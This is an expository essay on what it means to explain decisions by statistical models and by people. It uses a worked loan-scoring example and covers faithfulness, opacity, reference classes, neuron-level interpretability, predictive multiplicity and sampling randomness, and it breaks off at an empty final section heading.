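# Explaining the Decisions of Statistical Learning Systems and of People

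## What counts as explaining a decision

An explanation of a decision is an account of why a decider reached one outcome and not another. People have long asked judges, doctors, employers and lenders for such accounts, and they now also ask for them when a computer program scores an application or a scan using patterns in past cases. Computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers disagree about how far programs and people can provide them. Some of the disagreement is about facts, and some arises because "explanation" can mean several things. A decider that can give one kind of explanation may be unable to give another.

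Suppose a woman applies for a bank loan, and a loan officer turns her down after seeing in her file that she defaulted on an earlier loan and recently moved house. If she asks why, he can name those two facts, tell her which bank policy he followed, and send her to his manager if she wants to complain. It is harder for him to assure her that he decided because of those facts and not because of her accent or a bad morning. Now suppose instead that a statistical model gives the same file a score of 0.2, and the bank's software turns down every application that scores under 0.5. A clerk can read her both numbers, but can add nothing unless somebody has worked out what in the file produced the 0.2. Besold and Uckelman (2018), discussing a nearly identical case in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, argue that "the algorithm outputted a 'no'" may be a reason for the refusal,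 but gives the applicant no more insight than "because I said so" gives a child who wants more candy.

### A model with two inputs

The bank's model takes two facts about each applicant. D is 1 for someone with a past default and 0 for anyone else; M is 1 for someone who moved recently and 0 for anyone else. The model turns them into a repayment score,

f = 0.9 − 0.3D − 0.1M − 0.3DM,

and the bank approves at 0.5 or above. The product DM equals 1 only when D and M both do, so the last term takes a further 0.3 from people who have defaulted and moved, and nothing from anyone else. That leaves four possible scores.

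| Past default (D) | Recent move (M) | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | approval |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | approval |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | approval |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | refusal |

The applicant is in the bottom row, with both a default and a move. A default alone lowers her score by 0.3 and a move alone by 0.1, and either would have left her above the cutoff. Together they lower it by 0.7, which puts her below the cutoff.

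A lender would normally get such a formula through statistical learning, which is the practice of fitting a function to many past cases so that it predicts well on new cases from the same population. The lender collects records of earlier borrowers. Each record contains features, which are the facts the model will take as input, and an outcome, which is whether the borrower repaid. An engineer chooses a general form for the function and leaves some of its numbers open (four in the loan formula). A training program then tries values for these numbers, compares the resulting predictions with what the borrowers did, and adjusts the values to reduce the error, repeating this until further adjustments stop helping. Finally, the engineer tests the function on records that the program never used.

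With two yes/no features, this amounts to counting. Past borrowers fall into four groups, and the best score for each group is the share of it that repaid, so a score of 0.2 for people with a default and a recent move means that about one in five of them repaid. Models in actual use are rarely this simple. According to Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, such models often have a great many input variables, and optimisation over large datasets often produces complicated and unintuitive mathematical relationships between inputs and outputs.

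The decision also depends on the cut-off applied to the score. Someone at the bank chose 0.5, presumably by weighing what a bad loan costs against what a good one earns. A different cut-off would have changed who got a loan without any change to the model. At 0.65, for example, people with a default and no recent move would also be refused.

### Four things the applicant might be asking for

When she asks "why?", she may be asking what caused the decision. For the model, the cause is the formula plus the values D = 1 and M = 1, and anyone who can subtract can follow the calculation from 0.9 down to 0.2. For the officer, the cause is whatever went on in his head before he decided.

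The question can also be about the decider's reasons, the considerations he took to favour refusing and acted on. Philosophers distinguish these from good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. A good reason for the tax may be that it will help reduce child obesity, but the government acts because several ministers hold stock in a maker of low-sugar drinks and stand to profit. The same entry uses Othello to show that the reason someone acts on can differ even from the reason that explains his action. Othello kills Desdemona over her infidelity, but she was faithful, so his false belief explains the killing, though nothing justifies it.

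The loan officer has reasons in this sense, good or bad, but the formula has none. The default and the move cause the low score, but calculating the score involves no judgement that they count in favour of refusing anybody. The nearest thing to a reason lies with the people who chose the features and the cut-off.

A justification shows that the decision was right, or at least permitted. The bank might point out that only one in five such borrowers repays and that it cannot lend at those odds. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which deals with reason-giving in law, treats explanation as one part of justification, with the decider first naming the main factors and then saying why the outcome was just. The loan example suggests that a justification need not include an explanation. If the officer refused because he disliked the applicant's accent, the bank's argument about repayment odds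 is still just as good, even though it leaves out why he refused.

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone reached a conclusion) and the context of justification (how they defend it). People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not to report which neurons fired. Górski thinks a bank's customer should get the same kind of explanation instead of weights and formulas.

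That seems right about what most customers can use, but a justification alone doesn't reveal the officer's actual reason for the decision. According to *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), fair procedure should protect people from accidentally justified decisions as well as unjustified ones, and the powerful ought to make the right decision for the right reasons. The officer who dislikes accents made the right decision in this case by luck. The next applicant with the same accent may have a spotless record, and the bank's sound defence of the first refusal would not warn her that the officer might refuse her because of her accent.

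The applicant may want the bank to disclose its procedure: who or what decides, from which data, in what steps, and with what chance of review. Cofone and Strandburg point out that an organisation can disclose a system's objectives, training data and error rates even when no one can follow the computation. If the bank published all of that about its loan model, the applicant would still not know how much her move had counted. From the formula alone, she would learn exactly what produced her 0.2, but not whether moving house ought to count against anyone or whom to write to.

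### One case or the whole system

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) compares explaining how a bank's model works to explaining how to bake a cake, since both can be done by laying out the rules without mentioning a particular decision or cake. The paper adds that people asking about a decision usually want the reasons for that one outcome. Computer scientists call an account of the whole system global and an account of a single case local.

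A factor's importance overall can differ widely from its importance in a single decision. In Górski's example, a model gives income half the weight overall, but credit history settles one application. In the loan model, if one applicant in ten has a past default, and people with and without defaults move equally often, a recent move lowers the score by 0.13 on average and so looks like a minor factor. But it lowered this applicant's score by 0.4, from 0.6 to 0.2, and caused her to be refused the loan.

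Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose that an explanation should let an observer tell how far a given input influenced the output. This means answering at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases were decided differently. All three questions have answers for the loan model. The main factors were the default and the move, removing either would have led to approval, and a neighbour with the same default got her loan because she had not moved. A loan officer could give answers of the same form, but they would not necessarily be true.

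### Faithful and plausible accounts

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that led to the model's output, and plausible if it convinces the people who hear it. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives nearly the same definitions and stresses that a plausible explanation can seem logical and coherent even if it is incorrect. Both terms also apply to people's accounts of their own decisions.

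"We refused you because you once defaulted" is a plausible explanation for a bank to give, in that most people would accept it, but it is at best half faithful to this model, which approves people with a default and no recent move. A printout of every parameter in a large model is perfectly faithful but convinces no one. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) states that neither property implies the other, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can deceive users about how the model behaves. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst case when, for instance, a judge reads a prediction of reoffending alongside a plausible but false explanation of how the model reached it.

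A listener also cannot detect the problem by inspecting the explanation. People who need an explanation don't already understand the model, so their approval measures only how plausible the explanation is. Better performance by users is also weak evidence that an explanation describes how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because the nicer-looking ones go with correct answers, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answers.

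Some designers now aim for plausibility. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they spot fake product reviews, then had a language model write explanations around the cues those people mentioned. In a test with 166 participants, these explanations had advantages over highlighted words in understandability, satisfaction, trust and persuasiveness, all of which are readers' impressions. The study is good evidence that people prefer explanations in their own terms, but it doesn't show whether the program that classified the reviews relied on anything like those cues.

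Faithfulness itself is harder to measure. No one can observe a language model's decision process directly, so researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the results of these tests vary across tasks and models, and describes the problem as unsolved. Jacovi and Goldberg had argued that explanations should be judged on whether they are faithful *enough*, rather than strictly faithful, because any explanation simplifies and so loses information. Telling an applicant "Your default and your recent move together brought you under our cut-off" leaves out every number but would be enough for most purposes. "You defaulted" names a real cause, but it would leave her believing that she must wait years for her record to clear, when a period at one address would be enough.

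### What people want explanations for

How faithful an explanation must be therefore depends on what the applicant wants to do with it. Under Besold and Uckelman's definition, a reason counts as an explanation only if it is at least approximately true, bears on the purpose of the question, and lets the hearer act in a more informed way. In a physics lesson, wavelengths of light explain why a car is red, but in a chat about a friend's new car, the explanation is the owner's favourite colour.

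If the applicant wants to contest the refusal, she needs to know which recorded facts counted, because if the bank has recorded a move she never made, her true score is 0.6 and she should get the loan. If she accepts the refusal but wants a different result next time, the useful facts are the ones she can change. Górski notes that a statement of what would have reversed a decision is not always advice, since a person can't become younger but may be able to cancel some credit cards. The applicant can't undo a past default either, but her move will stop counting as recent after enough time.

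Some people want explanations because they are concerned with other people's cases. An engineer looking for errors will care less about this applicant than about the group she belongs to, and might ask whether the extra 0.3 is based on thousands of past borrowers or on a dozen. A regulator or journalist may want to hold someone to account, and the formula alone is little help with that. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* requires an explanation for this purpose to show how people helped cause the decision. In the loan example, those people are whoever decided to record house moves and whoever set the cut-off.

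None of this shows that every decision calls for an explanation. Explanations take time, and a doctor who explained each diagnosis to a colleague would see fewer patients. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that society tends to demand one when the decision affects someone other than the decider, when knowing about a mistake would be of some use, and when there is some ground to suspect a mistake. An investor who loses his own savings owes nobody an account; one who loses a client's money may. The loan applicant easily meets the conditions about effect and use. Her ground for suspicion might be that the bank never looked at her credit report, or that the neighbour with the same default got a loan. (Whether she also has a legal right to an answer depends on where she lives.)

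### Opacity, secrecy, training and scale

Sometimes the applicant gets no useful answer, for any of several reasons. *Data over dialogue* (2025), an article about AI in medicine, describes three that Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016 and many later writers have adopted. Developers may conceal how a system works. Users may lack the technical training to understand it. Or the model's mathematics, optimised over a very large number of dimensions, may not match the scale and style of human reasoning, so that no account in ordinary terms captures what the model does. Burrell calls all three opacity. In the stricter sense, a decider is opaque when no one can fully state its actual grounds in terms a person can follow, and only the third fits that description.

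The loan formula shows why the strict sense is worth keeping. If the bank locks the formula in a safe, it is secret, but whoever opens the safe will understand it in a minute. If the applicant never learned algebra, a friend can talk her through it.

Size is a further obstacle, and it does not fit neatly into Burrell's scheme. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes that people competent to understand a machine in principle may fail in practice because it has too many nodes and weights to go through. A points table, for example, might have ten thousand lines, each as plain as "past default, minus three". No clerk could add it up at the counter, but a computer could pick out the ten lines that mattered most, and the applicant would understand every one. Under the mismatch Burrell describes, picking out the ten largest numbers inside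 the model may not help, because they need not correspond to anything a banker or borrower has a word for.

*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) divides opacity differently, into three kinds. "Shallow" opacity comes from power structures, and "standard" opacity comes from the method of processing. "Deep" opacity concerns the information in the data and how well conclusions about it hold up when new methods or more data become available. The shallow and standard kinds correspond roughly to Burrell's concealment and mismatch. The deep kind has more to do with privacy than with why a particular person got a particular result.

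*The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) recommends addressing lack of training through education and independent experts who advise the people affected. For models that are inherently hard to interpret, it recommends simpler ones that people can read, though these may be less accurate. Cofone and Strandburg reply, in effect, that the loss of accuracy is often small, and that the organisation using a model chose it and so controls how inscrutable it is. They are wary of claims that nothing can be explained, since such claims can also shield an organisation from scrutiny.

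Concealment is harder to remove, because companies and governments benefit from it. New York City keeps the details of its school admissions lottery from parents, and officials cite trade secrecy and the fear that parents would game the system. Cofone and Strandburg accept that gaming happens, but only under narrow conditions. The criterion must be a loose proxy for what the decider cares about, people must be able to change the relevant fact, changing it must be worth the effort, and the change must improve their result without making them more deserving of it. In the loan example, no one can undo a past default, so a bank that revealed how much weight it gives to one would give applicants nothing to exploit. But someone might hide a recent move by giving a parent's address. The fear of gaming could therefore justify some secrecy about how the bank treats recent moves, but not about how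 it treats defaults.

Human decisions can be hard to explain in the same ways. An officer may keep his reasons to himself or state them in banking jargon, but a persistent questioner could get them out of him in either case. If he does not know his reasons, a duty to disclose them will not help. The argument that machines should face no stricter demand for explanation than people do starts from the claim that officers often do not know their reasons.

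## Why a model fitted to a population is hard to explain for one person

Statistical models are hard to explain for a reason that doesn't depend on how well loan officers know their own minds. Part of the difficulty appears even in the bank's small formula, which anyone can calculate, because the training program fitted it to a population and the applicant is asking about herself.

### What training aims at

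A training program needs a measure of error, so engineers supply a loss function, which assigns each prediction a penalty according to how far it is from what happened. The program then looks for the function f with the lowest average penalty over n past cases,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ stands for the features of borrower i, yᵢ is 1 if that borrower repaid and 0 if not, and ℓ is the loss. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, describe a standard choice for yes/no predictions: a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average is then the share of past cases that the model gets wrong. For scores like the bank's, a common choice is the squared error, (f − y)².

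Suppose the bank has records of 1,000 past borrowers.

| Group | Borrowers | Repaid | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither default nor move | 700 | 630 | 0.9 |
| Default only | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Move only | 100 | 80 | 0.8 |
| Default and move | 100 | 20 | 0.2 |

The 100 people in the bottom row have identical inputs, so any function must give them all the same score, s. The 20 who repaid each add (1 − s)² to the total loss and the 80 who did not each add s². Their average loss is 0.2(1 − s)² + 0.8s², which simplifies to 0.16 + (s − 0.2)². It is lowest when s is 0.2, the share who repaid. The average loss is still 0.16 at that score because no single score can match both outcomes.

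The same reasoning applies to every combination of features. With unlimited data and a flexible enough function, the ideal result of training is the conditional distribution P(outcome | features), which is how often each outcome occurs among people with given features. This distribution describes a population. If the applicant had been one of the 1,000, her own case would have made up a thousandth of the average. The training objective also doesn't reward finding out why anybody failed to repay, because a feature that is only correlated with failure can lower the loss as much as one that causes it.

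A score is calibrated if the people who receive it have the outcome as often as the score implies. The bank's 0.2 is calibrated if 20 of every 100 people with a default and a recent move repay. The bank refuses all 100, including the 20 who would repay, and nobody can pick out those 20 using D and M alone. The applicant can't learn from the 0.2 whether she would repay or, if she wouldn't, why not.

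Calibration is also a fairly weak standard. Of the 1,000 borrowers, 790 repaid, so a model that gave every applicant a 0.79 probability of repaying would be perfectly calibrated, though it would not distinguish between applicants.

### Which group counts as hers

A reference class is the group of similar cases whose frequency supplies the probability for one case. The applicant belongs to several, because she has defaulted and has recently moved. In the bank's records, 80 of 200 defaulters repaid, as did 100 of 200 recent movers. These groups share 100 people, of whom 20 repaid. Her score is therefore 0.4 based on her default alone, 0.5 based on her move alone, and 0.2 based on both. All three frequencies are correct, but a bank that recorded only moves would give her the loan, since 0.5 meets the cut-off, while a bank that recorded only defaults would refuse her. Philosophers call the question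 of which frequency applies to her the reference class problem.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. His advice favours 0.2 over the other two scores, but only because of what the bank happened to record. Suppose that 20 of the 100 people with a default and a move had moved to start a new job, and that 15 of those 20 repaid, compared with 5 of the other 80. If the bank had asked about jobs, an applicant who moved for one would score 0.75 and get her loan, and the rest would score about 0.06. The old score of 0.2 would still be calibrated for the 100 people as a group.

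Narrower classes also contain fewer people. A repayment rate based on 20 borrowers is a rough estimate. The narrowest class contains only the applicant, and its repayment rate is either 0 or 1 and unknown until the loan falls due.

Singh and Castillo's data show the same problem on a larger scale. They study RisCanvi, a tool that prison staff in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, 39 per cent were followed by a new prison sentence within five years. The rate was 50 per cent for people under 30, 47 per cent for women and 37 per cent for nationals. A 25-year-old woman who is a national belongs to all three groups. Staff could look up the rate for women under 30 who are nationals, but that group is small, because only 655 of the releases were of women.

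RisCanvi uses 43 features. Even if each were a yes/no question, there would be 2⁴³ possible combinations, nearly nine trillion, or about half a billion for every release in the data. Hardly any prisoner has an exact match, so engineers can no longer rely on counting people like her. They instead assume a shape for the function, for example that each feature adds a fixed amount to the risk score. They can then estimate each amount from people who share that feature but differ in most other ways. A prisoner's score therefore depends largely on people unlike her and on the shape the engineers chose.

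### Whether a frequency can explain a single event

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether statistics of this kind explain anything about one case. Carl Hempel, in essays of the 1960s, treated a statistical explanation as an argument that the event was highly probable. In his best-known example, a patient's recovery from a streptococcus infection after taking penicillin is explained by the fact that most patients who take penicillin for it recover. A bank could make the same kind of argument about a borrower who failed to repay. She had an earlier default and a recent move, and 80 per cent of people with both fail to repay, so her failure was likely.

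Hempel saw that further facts can overturn such an argument. For example, if the patient's strain resists penicillin, recovery becomes unlikely. He therefore required the argument to take account of all the relevant facts known at the time. If the bank learned that the borrower had moved for a new job, it could no longer use the 80 per cent figure to explain her failure.

Hempel's critics replied that a high probability is neither sufficient nor necessary for an explanation. A man who takes vitamin C for a cold will very probably recover within a fortnight, but so will a man who takes nothing, so the vitamin C doesn't explain the recovery. Only a minority of people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, a late complication, yet untreated syphilis helps explain why a patient has paresis, because nobody gets it otherwise. Requiring a high probability also gives an odd result for the loan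 records. On Hempel's account, the default and the move can explain why 80 people failed to repay, but there is no explanation for why the other 20 repaid, because the probability of repayment was only 0.2.

Wesley Salmon offered the main alternative in 1971. He held that an explanation should list the factors that change the probability of the outcome, whether the resulting probability is high or low. Within a class A, a factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). To explain a case, one divides the class by relevant factors until no further factor would change the probability within any group, then states each group's probability and which group the case belongs to. Vitamin C is left out because it makes no difference. For the borrower, one would start with the 0.79 for everybody, then say that a default lowers it to 0.4 and a recent move lowers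 it further to 0.2.

The same facts therefore explain the failure of the 80 and the repayment of the 20 equally well, a consequence that many philosophers dislike but Salmon accepted. If an outcome is truly a matter of chance, then once someone has stated the chance and everything that affects it, they can say nothing more about why one result occurred and not the other. This position is reasonable for radioactive decay but much less convincing for loans, because the new-job example shows how easily a group with one score could contain people with very different prospects. Much of the uncertainty in a score of 0.2 probably comes from facts the bank never recorded.

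Salmon later decided that statistical relevance was only evidence for an explanation, and that the explanation had to describe causes. A falling barometer makes a storm more probable without causing it, and a recent move might be related to missed payments in the same way.

Either account is also hard to apply to the applicant, because both explain events that have happened. The bank refused her the loan, so she can never fail to repay it, and the only event she can ask about is the refusal.

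### Three questions that sound alike

An applicant who asks why a model refused her may want to know why the model gave this output, why training produced this model, or why the pattern it learned exists in the world. The answers can differ greatly, as they do for the extra 0.3 that the loan formula subtracts for people with both a default and a move.

For the output, the formula and her two inputs are enough.

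The extra 0.3 is in the formula because of the records and a choice the engineer made. Without the 0.3, people with both features would score 0.5, but only 20 of 100 such people repaid. The formula could include it only because the engineer allowed for a product of D and M. If she had left the product out and let the program find the best remaining formula under squared error, the applicant would have scored about 0.30, and people with only a default would have scored about 0.50 instead of 0.6.

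The choice of what to optimise also matters. Reed, Grieman and Early (2021), in *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*, point out that a self-driving car optimised to have fewer accidents than human drivers might still have more fatal ones. They add that a figure such as 95 per cent accuracy measures a system's overall performance but gives people little or no information about how it handled one case.

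We can't tell from the formula or the records why people with both features repay so rarely. They may have lost their jobs, and so missed payments and moved somewhere cheaper. Or the bank may be sending its reminders to their old addresses. The same data fit both explanations, but if the second is right, the bank could solve much of the problem by updating the addresses.

The way outcomes were recorded may also partly explain the pattern. Singh and Castillo note that people sometimes return to prison for a crime they committed before their first sentence, so a return does not always mean a new offence. Some other risk tools learn from re-arrests, and arrest rates often differ between demographic groups. A model trained on arrests could give someone a high score partly because of where police patrol.

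These questions about training and the world arise even when a model is interpretable, because interpretability makes only the output easy to explain. In a large model, the output is hard to explain too.

### Why outputs are hard to explain in large models

Interactions between features cause some of the difficulty. In the loan formula, a recent move subtracts 0.1 for someone without a default and 0.4 for someone with one, so the effect of a move depends on whether the person has defaulted. With 43 features, there are 903 pairs and 12,341 groups of three. If a model allows all of these to interact, the effect of a move can differ for every combination of the other features, and no short list of effects will describe the model's behaviour.

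Large language models are also hard to explain because of their size. They contain billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* explains that researchers know the arithmetic of a trained network exactly but don't understand why it produces the behaviour they see.

The parts of the calculation may also fail to correspond to anything people have a word for. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, usually called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and usually passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A small network can reproduce the loan formula with three units:

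p = D + M, q = D − M, r = max(0, p − 1),

f = 0.9 − 0.2p − 0.1q − 0.3r.

This gives the same four scores as before. For the applicant, p is 2, q is 0 and r is 1, so her score is 0.9 − 0.4 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.2. The unit r is easy to interpret because it is 1 only for people with both a default and a move. But no unit stands for a default alone, because a default raises both p and q by 1. An engineer who looked only at q could not distinguish this applicant from someone who had neither defaulted nor moved, because q is 0 for both.

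The mixing is easy to undo here, since D is half of p + q. But in a network with millions of neurons, researchers do not know in advance which concepts to look for or how many units each is spread over.

More troublingly, single neurons in real networks seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in Inception v1, an image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons, in combinations that seldom interfere with each other. On this view, labelling neurons one by one was a poor way to understand a network. Many researchers instead trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixed activity into a larger number of cleaner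 features, and then studied those.

### The single-neuron findings of 2026

Several studies in 2026 found neurons more understandable than this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features as units for tracing how a language model reaches an output. A trace is more useful if it involves fewer units, and by that measure neurons did as well as the features.

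In October, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped establish the older view, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7 per cent have two related functions, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure.

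Better tools and newer models account for part of the change, but Cammarata also suggests that a neuron's inputs can look unrelated because of how the neuron developed during training. One neuron he followed through training first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might have called the mixture arbitrary. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

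In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of neurons are accurate. They had AI agents describe neurons in another Qwen model, then gave only the description to a second model, which had to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage of text. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. This is a stronger test than judging whether a description sounds right, because a plausible but false description should fail it. But using random text makes the test easier, because random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. They also found that some neurons are polysemantic.

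In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for a question about a password-cracking program and for a question about a Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so the neuron has a consistent effect even though the questions seem unrelated. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact.

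Critics of Cammarata's essay think this does not bring anyone much closer to explaining one output. *MIT Technology Review*, as summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), reported that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of a top model's workings that anyone understands at under 0.01 per cent.

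An explanation of one prediction might also have to cover many thousands of neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token, a word or piece of a word, for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. If each neuron had a perfect one-line label, the labels for one token in the largest model would fill more than 5,700 pages at fifty lines to a page.

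Many of those neurons presumably deal with grammar and other matters that an applicant would not care about, so an account of one decision might be far shorter. But someone would still have to work out which neurons mattered and how they affected one another, which labels do not show. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, note that a large weight may connect two understandable components that are never active together in practice. Anyone reading the weights would see an apparent connection that does not affect the model's behavior.

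If the neuron findings hold up, Burrell's mismatch between the mathematics and human concepts would matter less for large models, and the main obstacle to understanding them would be the amount of material. A large model would then be somewhat more like a points table with ten thousand lines, although its neurons do not simply add up as the lines of a table do. Nobody has yet reduced the whole calculation to something a person could follow, and some researchers have turned to narrower goals. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team, which long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into components, now puts more of its effort into work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

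### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even a complete explanation of a model's output would not tell the applicant why the bank used that model. Suppose the bank trains two models and tests both on 1,000 past applicants whose outcomes it knows. Each model is wrong about 100 people, including 60 whom both models get wrong.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 860 | 40 |
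| Model A wrong | 40 | 60 |

Both models are 90 per cent accurate, but they disagree about the 80 people whom exactly one of them gets wrong. If the bank has no other reason to prefer A to B, its choice decides the result for those 80 people without any evidence that it chose the better model. Computer scientists call this disagreement between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity. It can arise from many ordinary decisions in building a model. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) lists the model's architecture, the settings of the training program, the randomness in training and the criteria for evaluation.

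The two models' overall accuracy limits how many people they can disagree about but does not determine the number. With 100 errors each, they would disagree about nobody if they made all the same errors and about 200 people if they shared none. More generally, researchers study the set of all models whose error is within some small margin of the best model's. They call it a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime.

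How often similarly accurate models disagree about a person depends on the data and on what researchers count as disagreement. In 2020 Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun studied records of American defendants whom COMPAS, a commercial tool, had scored for the risk of reoffending. They found a model that was only 1 per cent less accurate than the best model but gave a different prediction for more than 17 per cent of people. Choosing among all the models within that margin could change the prediction for 44 per cent of people.

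Singh and Castillo found a milder problem in the Catalan prison data. Models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups agreed substantially more often than they would in the worst case. This is compatible with the finding of Marx and colleagues, who searched for the competing models that disagreed most with the best one, whereas Singh and Castillo measured self-consistency, the probability that two models drawn at random from a set agree about a given person. If seven of ten models would refuse a loan applicant and three would approve her, two models drawn with replacement agree about her with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. An applicant whom all ten would refuse has a self-consistency of 1, and so has little reason to object to the bank's choice among them.

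An applicant might still get a different explanation from each model. Singh and Castillo observe that models with different coefficients often give the same predictions. Two models with equal overall accuracy might both refuse her, one because of her default and the other because of her short time with her employer. Each explanation would be faithful to its own model, but wouldn't show that the feature makes people like her fail to repay.

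*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) distinguishes multiplicity from uncertainty, two ideas that are easy to confuse. The applicant's 0.2 expresses uncertainty, since she might repay, but there is no multiplicity if every good model gives her 0.2. Conversely, two models may reach opposite conclusions about the same person, each with little uncertainty.

There is disagreement about whether it is fair to call the resulting decisions arbitrary. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a paper on medicine, uses the word and warns that conflicting predictions can lead to inconsistent treatment and harm patients. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) says that decisions are difficult to justify on substantive grounds when they depend on which of several equally defensible models is in use. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*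 adds that someone whose result is sensitive to the choice of model is also more exposed to model updates. For example, an applicant might wait until her move no longer counts as recent, but by then the bank may have replaced the model with an equally accurate one that refuses her for another reason.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman have argued that the real harm of arbitrary decisions comes from their scale, and that a decision is not wrong simply for being arbitrary. If one bank's model refuses an applicant because of an accident of training, she can go to another bank, but if every bank uses the same model, she can't borrow from any of them.

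Part of the dispute comes from confusing whether a decision is arbitrary with whether the choice of model is. The decision about one of the 80 people is not arbitrary in the sense that model A calculated it from her file and would give the same result for an identical file. But the choice of model A over model B is arbitrary if nothing the bank knows favours it. A complete explanation of A's output can leave this out, and a person who learned only that her default counted against her would not suspect that an equally good model would have approved her.

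Banks could reduce this disagreement between models. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* found that combining several models by vote, and giving no answer when they disagree too much, reduced conflicting predictions and improved accuracy. Models with more capacity also disagreed less where the extra capacity made them more accurate. Singh and Castillo note that combining models makes the result harder to interpret. They propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the good models assigns. A bank that followed the same rule would approve all 80 disputed applicants and would lose money on those who failed to repay.

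Multiplicity also lets an organisation look among equally accurate models for one with smaller gaps in error rates between groups, or for one that people can read. If a person makes the final decision, conflicting scores may not lead to conflicting results. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* observes that most studies of multiplicity have measured disagreement between models without checking whether it affects people's final decisions.

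### Decisions that are partly a random draw

The bank's formula gives the same score every time it runs on the same file, but a language model often gives different answers to the same question. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities.

Suppose a bank asks a language model to read an applicant's file and answer with one word, and the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "refuse" and 0.3 to "approve". The software generates a random number between 0 and 1 and answers "refuse" if the number is below 0.7. These probabilities are the chances of each answer, not estimates of whether she will repay, and about three runs in ten on the same file would end in approval. The file and the model explain why the chance of refusal was 0.7, but only the random number explains why she was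 refused rather than approved on this run.

Salmon's view of chance events fits this case better than it fits loan repayment, because here someone can state the exact probability and no further fact about the applicant would determine the result. If the model writes out its reasoning before the decision, chance affects the choice of every token. An early choice can change the outcome because each token affects the probabilities of later ones.

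Engineers can instead set the software to take the most probable token each time. This removes the deliberate random draw but hides the difference between an applicant whose chance of refusal was 0.51 and one whose chance was 0.99. A bank that kept the random draws could run the same file a hundred times and tell the applicant how many runs ended in refusal.

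## Methods that explain a single output, and what they leave out

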